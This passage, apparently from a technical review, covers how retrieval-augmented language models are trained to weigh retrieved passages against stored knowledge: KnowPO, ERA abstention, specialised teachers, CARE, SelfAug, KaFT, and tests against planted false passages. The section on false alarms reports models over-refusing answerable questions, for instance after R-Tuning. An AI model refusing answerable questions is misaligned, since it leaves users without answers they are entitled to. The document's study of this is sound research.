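The third row shows a weakness in the targets. Biden was no longer the candidate, but the training rewards that answer because the model has stored it. The first two rows reward Harris because a relevant passage names her, and they would reward a false answer if the passage gave one. Zhang and colleagues state that neither answer has to be correct, as long as they conflict. KnowPO therefore teaches a model to tell relevant text from irrelevant text, and treats relevant text as correct.

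Each context has four documents from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose human annotators marked which documents contain the answers to which questions. In a conflicting context, one document contains an answer that differs from the model's stored answer. This answer is either the real one or a false one that GPT-4 invented and the researchers swapped into the text. The other three documents don't contain an answer to the question. The rejected answers are either plausible but wrong names that GPT-4 picked from the context or answers the model gave without any context.

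The researchers trained the model with instruction tuning and then DPO. Below, "followed" is the share of conflicting contexts in which the model gave the passage's answer, and "kept" is the share of irrelevant contexts in which it gave its stored answer.

| Training | Baichuan2-7B, followed | Baichuan2-7B, kept | Llama2-13B, followed | Llama2-13B, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.51 | 9.80 | 52.71 | 11.95 |
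| Instruction tuning only | 71.09 | 36.50 | 75.96 | 42.87 |
| DPO only | 69.39 | 37.50 | 74.73 | 42.86 |
| Both | 80.64 | 38.77 | 76.11 | 44.64 |
| Both, answer lengths not matched | 54.45 | 43.45 | 61.36 | 50.30 |

Imitation through instruction tuning alone produced most of the gain, which is more than one would expect from the argument for preference pairs. Adding DPO raised the first figure by only 0.15 points for Llama2-13B, but by 9.55 points for Baichuan2-7B. The paper's headline gain of over 37% is a relative improvement over an earlier tuning method.

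The last row shows that preference training can teach a model an irrelevant difference. In the first version of the data, the preferred answers were often longer than the rejected ones, and answers from memory tended to be longer than answers from the passages. The model learned to favour longer answers, and therefore answers from memory. The researchers removed this length cue by rewriting all the answers in one format. They also used about equal numbers of pairs that discourage ignoring relevant contexts and pairs that discourage using irrelevant ones, because too many of either kind pushed the model toward the opposite error.

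On RGB, a test whose conflicting passages are all false, the share of false answers that Baichuan2-7B repeated rose from 65.0% to 93.5% after KnowPO training, which KnowPO counts as a success. Before training, the model was less likely to follow a passage when it was more confident in its stored answer. Training greatly weakened this link, although confidence is one of the few signals a model could use to resist a false passage.

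### Comparing confidence in the two answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, set a target that depends on the truth. They call it situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether or not the passage is correct. The score is the average of two accuracies,

$$SF = \frac{Acc_t + Acc_f}{2}$$

where $Acc_t$ is accuracy with correct passages and $Acc_f$ is accuracy with false ones. Neither blind trust nor blind distrust can score well. They reason that $Acc_f$ can't exceed the model's accuracy without passages, since a false passage can't supply a fact the model lacks. A model that knows 60% of the answers could therefore reach 100% and 60%, for a score of 80%.

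To choose between the two sources, a system can obtain one answer from memory and another from the passage and take the one with the higher average token probability. But the two kinds of probability are distributed differently, so a refined rule compares percentiles. Suppose the stored answer has a probability of 0.75, higher than 80% of the model's answers from memory, and the passage's answer has 0.92, higher than only 30% of its answers from passages. The raw numbers favour the passage and the percentiles favour memory. (These figures are invented.)

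Alternatively, the model can reason about which answer to trust. It produces both answers, recalls the facts behind its own, checks the passage against them and then decides. Reasoning beat the fixed rules for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, improving on simply adding the passage to the input by up to 24.2 and 17.8 points respectively. The fixed rules worked better for Llama-3-8B. Prompting alone therefore helped the stronger models, and the weaker one had more to gain from training.

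The training uses DPO on arguments that the model writes itself. If its stored answer is wrong, the researchers give it a correct passage and ask it to explain why the passage is right. That explanation becomes the preferred argument. They then tell the model, falsely, that the passage is wrong and its own answer is right, and the argument it writes in response becomes the rejected one. If the stored answer is right and the passage is false, the argument for the stored answer is preferred. In the Atlanta case, the model would learn to prefer its argument for London over its argument for Atlanta.

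The same model writes both arguments, so authorship doesn't indicate which is better. But the model knows the required conclusion before writing, so it may be learning from a rationalisation. Huang and colleagues report that this training improved Llama-3-8B by 8.9% on average, with gains both on datasets used in training and on others.

In prior-guided reasoning, a model first states what it knows and uses that to guide its reading of the documents, so it has to write more. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Prior-Guided Reasoning for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation under Conflicts*, try to avoid this extra text. Their method, BrPr, uses reinforcement learning with a random on-off switch that apparently removes the written statement from some training attempts, so the model has to learn to use its knowledge without writing it out. They report greater robustness to conflicts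 and noise. Mo and colleagues had found that showing two small models their own earlier answers did little to stop them accepting absurd trials, so any large benefit probably depends on the training.

### Adding a third choice: "I don't know"

The answer may be in neither the model's stored knowledge nor the retrieved passages, so ERA, a method from Shin and colleagues, also trains the model to abstain. They sample several answers from the model without passages and treat the fact as known if enough of them are correct. They then have GPT-4o check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. Together, the two checks sort questions into four cases.

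| Does the model know the answer? | Do the passages contain it? | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | An answer drawn from the passages, or "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | A wrong answer, or "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the correct one |

Rejecting a correct answer in the last case discourages lucky guesses. But the last two cases can be hard to tell apart. If the model doesn't know where a novelist died and one passage names a city, it should answer with that city if the passage is true and abstain if it is false.

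ERA gives more weight to training examples in which memory and evidence appear to conflict. Two small added networks, one for the input with passages and one for the input without, divide their belief among the four cases and set some aside as uncertainty. The conflict score is

$$\kappa = s_p u_r + u_p s_r$$

Here $\kappa$ is a score computed from the beliefs of two networks, and no longer measures copying. Each network has a belief $s$ that the passages contain the answer and a belief $u$ that they don't. The subscript $r$ marks the network that sees the passages, and $p$ marks the one that doesn't. If $s_p$ is 0.1, $u_p$ is 0.7, $s_r$ is 0.8 and $u_r$ is 0.1, then $\kappa$ is 0.57. The example's weight in the DPO loss rises with $\kappa$, but less so if the network that sees the passages is uncertain.

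The score's name is slightly misleading. Both networks train on the same label, and both $s$ and $u$ concern the retrieved passages. The network without the passages can only guess at their content from the question. If both networks did their task perfectly, they would agree and $\kappa$ would be zero, even when the stored answer is London and the passage supports Atlanta. Removing the second network lowered the abstention score, so that network helped in some way, though perhaps not by detecting contradictions.

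Shin and colleagues compared ERA with DTA, an earlier method that also uses DPO to teach abstention. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall on three question sets.

| Model | Method | Answering | Abstaining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DTA | 0.422 | 0.517 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | ERA | 0.573 | 0.520 | 0.545 |
| Llama3.1-8B | DTA | 0.516 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
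| Llama3.1-8B | ERA | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.604 |

On Qwen, nearly all the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. ERA abstained on 40.8% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 47.6% for DTA, but its abstentions were more often justified. These tests used ordinary search results from Wikipedia, where bad passages usually lack the answer and seldom state a false one. A second test covered news events from 2010 to 2025 and included passages with altered names. ERA's answering score there was about twice that of DTA, which abstained too readily.

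### A separate teacher for each kind of conflict

Even when the target is always the true answer, some training examples reward relying on the passage and others reward rejecting it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts*, argue that these examples pull a model's weights in opposite directions. They sort conflicts into three groups: grounding, where the passages are correct or partly relevant; arbitration, where they contradict each other or are irrelevant; and resistance, where they are false.

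The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each group, to act as teachers. A fourth copy, the student, then wrote its own answers to all the questions. For each answer, training reduced the difference between the student's token probabilities and those of the matching teacher:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid s_t)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{p_T(v \mid s_t)}$$

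Here $s_t$ is the input plus the first $t-1$ of the answer's $n$ tokens, $v$ ranges over the possible next tokens, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. Suppose the student gives Atlanta 0.8 and London 0.2, while the resistance teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The penalty for that token is 1.36, and it falls to 0.04 if the student moves to 0.2 and 0.8.

The full method gives extra weight to tokens where the student is confident but its prediction is far from its teacher's. Training starts with all the tokens and gradually narrows to those where the three teachers' predictions differ, such as the name of the city. After training, the student runs without the teachers or a label for the kind of conflict.

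The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B. TIP is a method with one general teacher.

| Method | Grounding | Arbitration | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 22.5 | 47.1 | 28.0 |
| Passages, no training | 42.6 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| Instruction tuning on all three groups | 49.7 | 67.5 | 22.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 52.1 | 72.0 | 36.9 |
| TIP | 54.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 |
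| Three teachers | 59.5 | 78.6 | 48.1 |

Specialised teachers gave the best result in every group, so the gain in resistance to false passages didn't come from a general distrust of retrieved text. After instruction tuning on the mixture, the model did worse with false passages than with none. On what appear to be the same questions, TRACE was about 4 points better with correct passages and about 7 points worse with false ones.

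The resistance score is 20 points above the model's accuracy without passages, so rejecting false evidence is only part of what improved. By Huang and colleagues' reasoning, a model that only chooses between its stored answer and the passage's should not score higher than it does without passages. As in the tests of TRACE, some of the false passages also contained useful evidence, and practice on similar questions may have improved the model's recall or the form of its answers.

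On ConflictQA, which was not used in training, the student scored 42.7%, compared with 39.7% for instruction tuning and 34.3% for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues also argue that the student kept its stored knowledge, because it matched the untrained model's score of 4.4% on TruthfulQA when given no passages. But no method scored above 5.4%. Exact matching is evidently a poor way to grade those questions, so the result is weak evidence that stored knowledge survived.

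### A switch the model never makes

Reinforcement learning can reward the answer "London" only if the model sometimes gives it. CANOE uses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model make several attempts at one question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt answers "Atlanta", every reward is 0 and equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

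Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this limit in an artificial world where they controlled what a model knew. They trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games in which a tool such as a key usually removes an obstacle such as a locked chest. The key works 80% of the time in most games. In a few, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. A failed key is therefore ambiguous evidence against what the model has learned. If the lock has changed in a share $\nu$ of games, the probability of a change after $k$ failures is

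$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

When $\nu$ is 5%, this is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, switching is the better choice if this value is above about 44%.

When the training games included the switch often enough, reinforcement learning improved the models' choices both after one failure and after two. It lowered their probability of using the hammer after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. Reinforcement learning is therefore not inherently biased toward what a model already knows.

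The researchers then made the right switch rarer in the games. When it appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, most runs learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups containing at least one winning switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. For the same total number of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones, because a second success in a group adds little. More training also helped. With four to eight times the original amount, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

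The same count of useful groups can be calculated for false passages. Suppose a model answers London in 1% of attempts, and training uses 500 questions with eight attempts each. Each group of eight attempts has a 7.7% chance of containing London, which gives about 39 useful groups. At 0.1%, there would be about four. The threshold of 35 comes from that artificial world and its training settings, and nobody has shown that it applies to large models reading documents. The researchers tried a 7-billion-parameter model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to test the count.

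The limit affects training a model to resist false passages more than training it to follow the passage. Before CANOE, LLaMA-3-8B already gave the passage's answer in 58.2% of cases, so most groups would have contained a success to reinforce. Before Wang and colleagues' training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the true answer to only 10.9% of questions with false passages, and the rate on the hardest questions must have been even lower.

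Other kinds of training can supply the correct answer even if the model never produces it. Instruction tuning puts London in the desired response, and DPO puts it in the preferred one. Wang and colleagues' student learns even when it answers Atlanta on every attempt, because the resistance teacher gives that token a low probability. A developer could use one of these methods until the model sometimes rejects a false passage unaided, and then begin reinforcement learning.

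## What the training costs in general ability

Training a model to reject false passages changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Jin and colleagues did not test general ability, so nobody knows what LLaMA2 7B lost when it gained nearly 30 points on Natural Questions. Later researchers have measured three separate negative effects.

| Cost | What goes wrong | How researchers measure it |
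|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | The model loses skills that the training didn't exercise | Scores on unrelated tests before and after training |
| False alarms | The model rejects sound evidence or reports a conflict where there is none | Accuracy on questions with sound passages, or the share of them that the model declines or flags |
| Errors from unfamiliar facts | The model learns to assert things it doesn't know | The share of true statements in what it writes without passages |

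### Forgetting other tasks

In *Conflict-Aware Soft Prompting for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) tuned two models on Natural Questions. If a model could answer a question without a passage, they trained it with an on-topic passage that lacked the answer. Otherwise, they used a passage that contained the answer. They then tested the models on other tasks, with one retrieved Wikipedia passage per question. For TruthfulQA, the models answered in sentences, which the researchers scored by word overlap with a reference answer. For FactKG, the models judged whether a claim was true or false. CARE, in the table, is the researchers' own remedy.

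| Model | Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | FactKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.9 | 65.9 | 27.7 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Direct tuning | 46.9 | 70.8 | 10.2 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-7B | CARE | 44.7 | 69.6 | 27.9 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 44.7 | 68.4 | 24.7 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Direct tuning | 47.2 | 71.1 | 10.0 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | CARE | 46.5 | 70.0 | 26.4 | 68.6 |

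Direct tuning helped with short factual questions and badly hurt the other two tasks. Lost knowledge can't explain the tuned LLaMA model's low score of 30.5% on FactKG, because a model that knew nothing could get about half the claims right by guessing. The tuned model probably gave answers other than "true" or "false".

Choi and colleagues' sample outputs also show that much of the measured damage is a failure to do the task in the form requested. Given the claim that an American astronaut was born in Karlsruhe, a model tuned with an earlier method, RetRobust, wrote "Neil Armstrong" and then labeled the answer true. When asked what the lines on a palm mean, the same model correctly answered that they mean nothing, but added an irrelevant line about follow-up questions, apparently carried over from its training examples. Such failures still matter to anyone who needs a true-or-false verdict.

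### CARE: a separate assessor

CARE avoids forgetting by keeping the answering model's weights fixed. It instead trains an assessor, a copy of the same model with added LoRA matrices. The assessor reads the question and the passage, followed by 16 "memory tokens", and produces one vector for each memory token. The answering model receives these 16 vectors in place of the passage's text.

In the first training stage, the assessor is trained on two million Wikipedia passages to compress each one into vectors from which the frozen model can reproduce it. Skipping this stage lowered accuracy on a Natural Questions validation set from 43.8% to 34.7%.

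The second stage teaches the assessor to convey how far to rely on a passage. Suppose the frozen model already answers London when someone asks where George Eliot died. The assessor then gets a passage about Eliot that doesn't mention London. If the model doesn't know, the assessor gets one that does. In both cases the target is London, and the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_0(r_j \mid E,q,r_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid E,q,r_{<j})\,\|\,p_T\big)$$

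Here $p_0$ is the frozen model's probability, $E$ is the set of 16 vectors, $q$ is the question and $r_j$ is the $j$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens. $D_{KL}$ is the measure Wang and colleagues used for the difference between a student's token probabilities and its teacher's. The teacher here, $p_T$, is the frozen model, given the full text of the passage when the passage is useful and no passage when it isn't. The second term therefore trains the assessor to produce vectors that have little effect when the passage is unhelpful.

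CARE raised Mistral's average score from 43.6 to 45.8 and LLaMA's from 44.0 to 46.7. The 5.0% gain in the paper's abstract is Mistral's relative improvement, or 2.2 points. On LLaMA, the best earlier method that left the model frozen averaged 45.3, 1.4 points below CARE. These averages count TruthfulQA twice, once for each of two measures of word overlap, which exaggerates the harm from direct tuning. Direct tuning did better than CARE on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

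Answering took 1.19 seconds per question, compared with 1.07 for ordinary RAG. Training adds a larger burden, because each answering model needs its own assessor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen vectors may be too few for a long document. The unhelpful passages used in training had to lack the answer but did not have to assert a wrong one, so the results provide little evidence about how the method handles planted falsehoods.

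### Remedies that change the model itself

A developer who does want to tune the answering model can try to limit the loss of general ability. *SelfAug* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this by tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a RAG dataset in which some questions have no answer. On CRAG, an output scores 1 if it is right, 0 if it gives no answer and −1 if it is wrong, and the table shows the average multiplied by 100. IFEval tests instruction following, MATH mathematics and MMLU general knowledge.

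| Training | CRAG | IFEval | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −13.11 | 71.90 | 69.56 | 74.23 |
| All weights | 9.59 | 45.10 | 53.84 | 72.24 |
| LoRA | 8.76 | 48.80 | 65.64 | 73.72 |
| LoRA, general examples mixed in | 6.22 | 58.04 | 68.36 | 73.56 |
| LoRA, responses rewritten by the model | 4.34 | 54.71 | 69.26 | 73.29 |
| LoRA, restricted weight changes | 2.40 | 63.77 | 68.78 | 74.45 |
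| LoRA with SelfAug | 10.94 | 62.11 | 69.46 | 74.04 |

The model's general knowledge hardly changed, but its ability to follow instructions fell by 23 points when it was trained with LoRA. The 72-billion-parameter version also fell, from 83.73% to 52.87%. Llama-3-8B lost only about 5 points after the same training, so the loss varies a good deal between model families.

Longer training examples made the forgetting worse. The LoRA model scored 58.23% on IFEval when the examples averaged 2,000 tokens and 50.28% when they averaged 8,000. Training a model to judge evidence requires several passages per example, so it is prone to this effect. More passes through the data and larger LoRA matrices also increased forgetting.

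LoRA alone only weakly protects general ability. It preserved 12 more points on MATH than tuning all the weights, but fewer than 4 more on IFEval. LoRA helped much more with another training set, RAG-Instruct. After training on that set, the LoRA model scored 76.83% on a programming test, while the fully tuned model scored 46.34%.

Mixing in general examples recovered about 9 points on IFEval but lowered the CRAG score by 2.5. The model generated both the instructions and the responses in these examples because suitable public data is scarce. Han and colleagues found that general instruction tuning made models more likely to accept false text in a user's message, so a developer who adds such data should remeasure the model's resistance to false passages.

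Having the model rewrite the desired responses in its own words keeps the training text close to what it would have written. This helped IFEval scores less and lowered CRAG scores more, and Huang and colleagues note that it works poorly when a response needs a fixed format. Forcing the LoRA changes to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the original weights preserved instruction following best, but the model learned the least about the new task.

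SelfAug adds a penalty to the usual loss $L$ on the response:

$$L_{total} = L + \mu\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_0(x)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ are the tuned and original models' next-token probabilities over the input $x$, and $\mu$ is usually 0.5. Training on the response teaches the model the new task, while training on the input keeps it close to its original behaviour. This requires no extra data.

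This use of the input seems safe even when a passage is false, because SelfAug trains the model only to give each word of the passage the same probability as before.

SelfAug had the best CRAG score and came second on IFEval, where the model still scored almost 10 points lower than before training. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and apparently report the best result, so SelfAug's 2-point lead over plain LoRA on CRAG may not be meaningful. They did not train on deliberate falsehoods.

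### Training on facts the model does not know

Besides weakening a model's skills, tuning can make it state more falsehoods when it has no passage to read. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study in which Llama-2 7B wrote short biographies. They made training biographies of 500 people in two ways, with and without retrieved passages. They then tested the tuned models on 183 other people using FActScore, the percentage of a biography's individual claims that are correct.

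| Version of Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No tuning, retrieved passages in the input | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better biographies preferred to its worse ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with passages preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

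The biographies written with passages were far more accurate, yet training on them produced a less accurate model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the biographies containing facts the model had never learned. The model could not learn thousands of new facts from 500 examples, but it could learn to write as if it knew such facts. The difference after ordinary tuning is only 2.2 points, and they give no margin of error. The DPO result is much stronger evidence, with about 14 more errors per biography than when the model trained on its own better and worse attempts.

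Lin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own answers to factual instructions and on human answers to the rest. Their full method also added preference pairs chosen for accuracy. It raised FActScore by 5.6 points over standard training, with no loss in instruction following.

With the biographies, the model's input contained only a person's name, so it had nothing to copy from. Training to judge evidence is different because a model can lower the loss by reading better when a truthful passage contains the answer. The danger comes from examples where the answer is in neither the passages nor the model's stored knowledge.

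In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from such examples using multiple-choice medical questions without passages. They arranged the options for each of 10,178 training questions in 10 orders and had the model answer each version 10 times. The share of correct answers shows how often the model already agrees with the training answer. They sorted the questions by this share and split them into four equal groups.

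Training LLaMA3-8B on only the quarter of the training data it knew least gave an average of 27.16% on six medical tests, compared with 54.38% after training on a random selection. On test questions that the original model had nearly always answered correctly, the model trained on the least-known quarter scored 25.08%, while a model trained on the best-known quarter scored 98.75%. Zhong and colleagues point out that the model trained on the least-known quarter did better on the hardest test questions, scoring 28.93%. But that is close to the score expected from guessing among four options, and the original model had scored below chance on those questions, so the training seems to have made the model guess.

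Their method, KaFT, keeps all the questions but gives each a weight $w_i$ in the loss:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$. The weight is 0.1 for the least-known quarter, 0.5 for the next and 1 for the other two. The table shows average accuracy on the six medical tests.

| Model | No tuning | Ordinary tuning | Least-known quarter removed | KaFT |
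|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.28 | 46.61 | 48.22 | 49.01 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 63.93 | 64.19 | 64.50 | 65.25 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.16 | 54.62 | 55.33 | 55.96 |
| LLaMA3-3B | 45.31 | 47.22 | 46.98 | 48.30 |

KaFT gained 1 to 2.4 points over ordinary tuning. For the two larger Mistral and LLaMA models, just removing the unfamiliar quarter gave at least half of that gain. Zhong and colleagues also report that KaFT reduced hallucination, but their test measured how well models detect invented content in other text, not how much they invent themselves.

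When neither the model nor the passages can answer a question in a training set with conflicting evidence, developers could give that example a low weight instead of training the model to respond "I don't know", which has a drawback of its own.

### False alarms

*R-Tuning* (2023) trains a model to decline questions beyond its stored knowledge, on the theory that ordinary instruction tuning causes hallucination by forcing it to complete an answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested what this training does to models that read retrieved passages. They sampled each model's answers to find the questions it could usually answer, and measured over-refusal as

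$$\text{over-refusal} = \frac{\text{answerable questions that the model refuses}}{\text{all answerable questions}}$$

When every passage was irrelevant, models of about 7 billion parameters often refused questions they could have answered, even without extra training. R-Tuning made this worse, probably because its examples contain no passages, so the model gets no practice in disregarding bad ones. Training on examples that included both useful and useless passages, with refusal as the desired response only if the model had no source for the answer, reduced these mistaken refusals. Zhou and colleagues add that better refusals did not always raise overall accuracy.

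Over-refusal with irrelevant passages is closely related to rejecting sound ones. Llama-3.1-8B rejected sound passages slightly more often even after Zhang and colleagues trained it on paired contexts.

CARE is a more extreme case. Choi and colleagues trained one version of the assessor only on unhelpful passages, and it learned to make the model ignore nearly everything. The model corrected 7.1% of the answers it had got wrong without passages, compared with 29.1% when the assessor was trained on the normal mixture. Resistance barely improved, with the share of originally right answers that the model kept rising from 76.6% to 77.6%.

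A model can raise false alarms without any change to its weights. Park, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, put worked examples into the prompts of three untuned models. The models had to answer from five passages or reply "conflict" if the passages disagreed. With five ordinary examples, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125) recognised 23.71% of conflicts on Natural Questions and answered 58.65% of the clean questions correctly. Replacing two of the five with examples of conflict raised conflict recognition to 31.57% but lowered accuracy on clean questions to 56.85%.

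With no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT reported conflicts unusually often, on 17.08% of the clean Natural Questions items compared with 2.25% for Llama3-70B. Some of these reports may have been correct, because the clean passages were ordinary search results and the researchers don't describe checking that the passages agreed with each other.

Steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a fixed direction while it runs, also lowers accuracy on data without conflicting context. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models kept much of their original accuracy on four such datasets, but that on some of them, steering toward the context reduced accuracy more than steering toward stored knowledge.

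### When the training pays

Suppose training gains $g$ percentage points on questions with misleading evidence and loses $l$ points on the rest. If $m$ is the share of questions with misleading evidence, overall accuracy rises only when $mg > (1-m)l$, which gives

$$m > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If training gains 20 points on questions with misleading evidence and loses 2 on the rest, it raises overall accuracy when more than about 9% of questions come with misleading evidence. The same calculation can be done with Park and colleagues' measured results, counting "conflict" as the right response to a conflict.

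| Model | Questions | Gain on conflicts | Loss on clean questions | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Natural Questions | 7.86 | 1.80 | 19% |
| ChatGPT | WebQuestions | 2.60 | 3.53 | 58% |
| Llama3-70B | Natural Questions | 10.79 | 1.80 | 14% |
| Llama3-70B | WebQuestions | 22.34 | −1.12 | None |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Natural Questions | 7.53 | 0.44 | 6% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | WebQuestions | 2.98 | 0.93 | 24% |

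Llama3-70B improved on both kinds of WebQuestions item, so the conflict examples would improve its overall performance no matter how often searches returned contradictory passages. On the same questions, they would improve ChatGPT's overall performance only if most searches returned contradictory passages.

Amiraz and colleagues' results with Llama-3.1-8B give a comparable figure for passages that lack the answer. Training the model on distracting passages instead of ordinary search results raised accuracy by 11.0 points when no passage was relevant and lowered it by 2.6 points when one was. The training therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 19% of questions have no relevant passage. The share in their Natural Questions test was evidently higher than that, since overall accuracy rose.

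The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine, repeating a planted falsehood may do far more harm than failing to answer. If each repeated falsehood counts five times as much as any other error, the gain of 20 counts as 100, and the break-even share drops from 9% to 2%. If the gain against a service's real falsehoods is only half the gain in the test, $g$ is 10 and the break-even share rises to 17%.

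If the model also handles requests that don't involve retrieval, the calculation should include forgetting as a separate term. Suppose these are half of all requests, and the training lowers accuracy on them by 5 points. With the original gain of 20 points and loss of 2, more than about 32% of the retrieval questions would have to come with misleading evidence for average accuracy to rise.

A service that trains with LoRA can avoid most of that loss in general ability by leaving out the added matrices for unrelated requests, which restores the original model exactly. This doesn't help when a retrieval question also includes an instruction, such as to answer with a one-word verdict.

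## Whether the learned judgement holds on unfamiliar falsehoods

A model tuned on conflicting evidence may score better because it has learned to compare passages with its stored knowledge, or to notice when a passage contradicts itself. Or it may have learned only that text in ChatGPT's style tends to come with a wrong answer. Any of these would have worked on Jin and colleagues' data, in which only the misleading passages came from ChatGPT. But distrusting ChatGPT's style does not help a model detect a false report written by a person, and it could make the model reject an accurate report that a program had polished.

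### Tests that separate the explanations

Changing who wrote the passages would show which habit a model has learned. The table lists the behaviour expected from a model that relies on only one habit.

| Test passage | Model that checks stored knowledge | Model that spots machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| False, from a different program | Rejects it if it knows the fact | Rejects it if the two programs write alike |
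| False, written by a person | Rejects it if it knows the fact | Accepts it |
| True, rewritten by the program behind the false passages | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| False, from the training program, about a fact the model never learned | Has no reason to reject it | Rejects it |

Hong and colleagues come closest to testing a discriminator on falsehoods from a different program. Their discriminator was trained on false passages from GPT-3.5-turbo and still caught most of those from GPT-4. But both programs came from OpenAI and may write alike, and the sound passages were ordinary retrieved text, so a discriminator that had only learned to recognise machine-written prose could have done as well.

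Testing on examples held back from the training data is a weaker test. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tunes a model that reads a message and can then submit a form, send a payment, share the message, schedule an event or do nothing. For generated misinformation, the desired response is always to do nothing and give a fixed refusal. The 196 test items came from the same run of 980 items as the training examples, so a good score would show that the model can handle new messages, but not that it can handle falsehoods from a new source. The paper also reports that tuning on genuine requests alone made the model more likely to act than before tuning.

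Wang and colleagues also tested their student model on a different kind of conflict, using ConflictQA, a dataset outside its training. Its small lead there is a modest sign of transfer. When Tu and colleagues included some counterfactual passages in a test, InstructRAG did worse than the untuned model. If they used the fine-tuned version of InstructRAG, practice at ignoring irrelevant text may not prepare a model for false text.

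The most informative tests would use errors written by people and true passages rewritten in the style of false ones. No results from either test are known for a model tuned to judge retrieved evidence, though some may exist. The closest results are for fake-news detectors, which classify an article as real or fake with no question to answer.

### What happened to fake-news detectors

*Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) varied the shares of human-written and machine-generated fakes in the training data. Detectors trained only on human-written news could also recognise machine-generated fakes, but those trained only on machine-generated fakes did worse on human-written ones. If the same is true of RAG, the usual training sets use the wrong kind of falsehood, because theirs are machine-generated and many of the errors on the web come from people.

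Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found that many existing detectors tended to flag machine-written text as fake and often passed human-written fakes as genuine. When they added true news stories, paraphrased by a language model, to the training data, accuracy improved on both human-written and machine-written news. A builder of conflict-enhanced training data could apply the same idea by having one program write both the truthful and the misleading passages, as was done for ConflictBank.

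A builder who only reads the passages may not notice the problem. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), people were mostly worse at spotting misinformation from ChatGPT than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. The detectors were worse at spotting the human-written misinformation, so they were probably responding to features of the text that people overlook.

Those stylistic features are weak evidence of whether a text is true. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), Potthast and colleagues found in 2018 that style separated hyperpartisan news from mainstream news fairly well, with a combined precision and recall score of 0.78, but scored only 0.46 at separating fake news from real. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) reports that false and true text from a language model are very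 similar in style. As honest writers come to use the same programs as dishonest ones, a model that learned to distrust machine prose will wrongly flag more true text without detecting more false text.

### When a true and a false passage look alike

Even with ideal training data, a model can't always tell a true passage from a false one. Suppose a user asks where a minor novelist died, the model never learned the answer, and the search returns one unlabelled passage that gives the city as Leeds. A false version could be identical except for naming Bradford, and nothing in either text would show which is true.

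Let $h$ be the share of truthful passages that a model accepts and $f$ the share of misleading ones. For questions about which it knows nothing, the two shares can differ only as far as the texts do:

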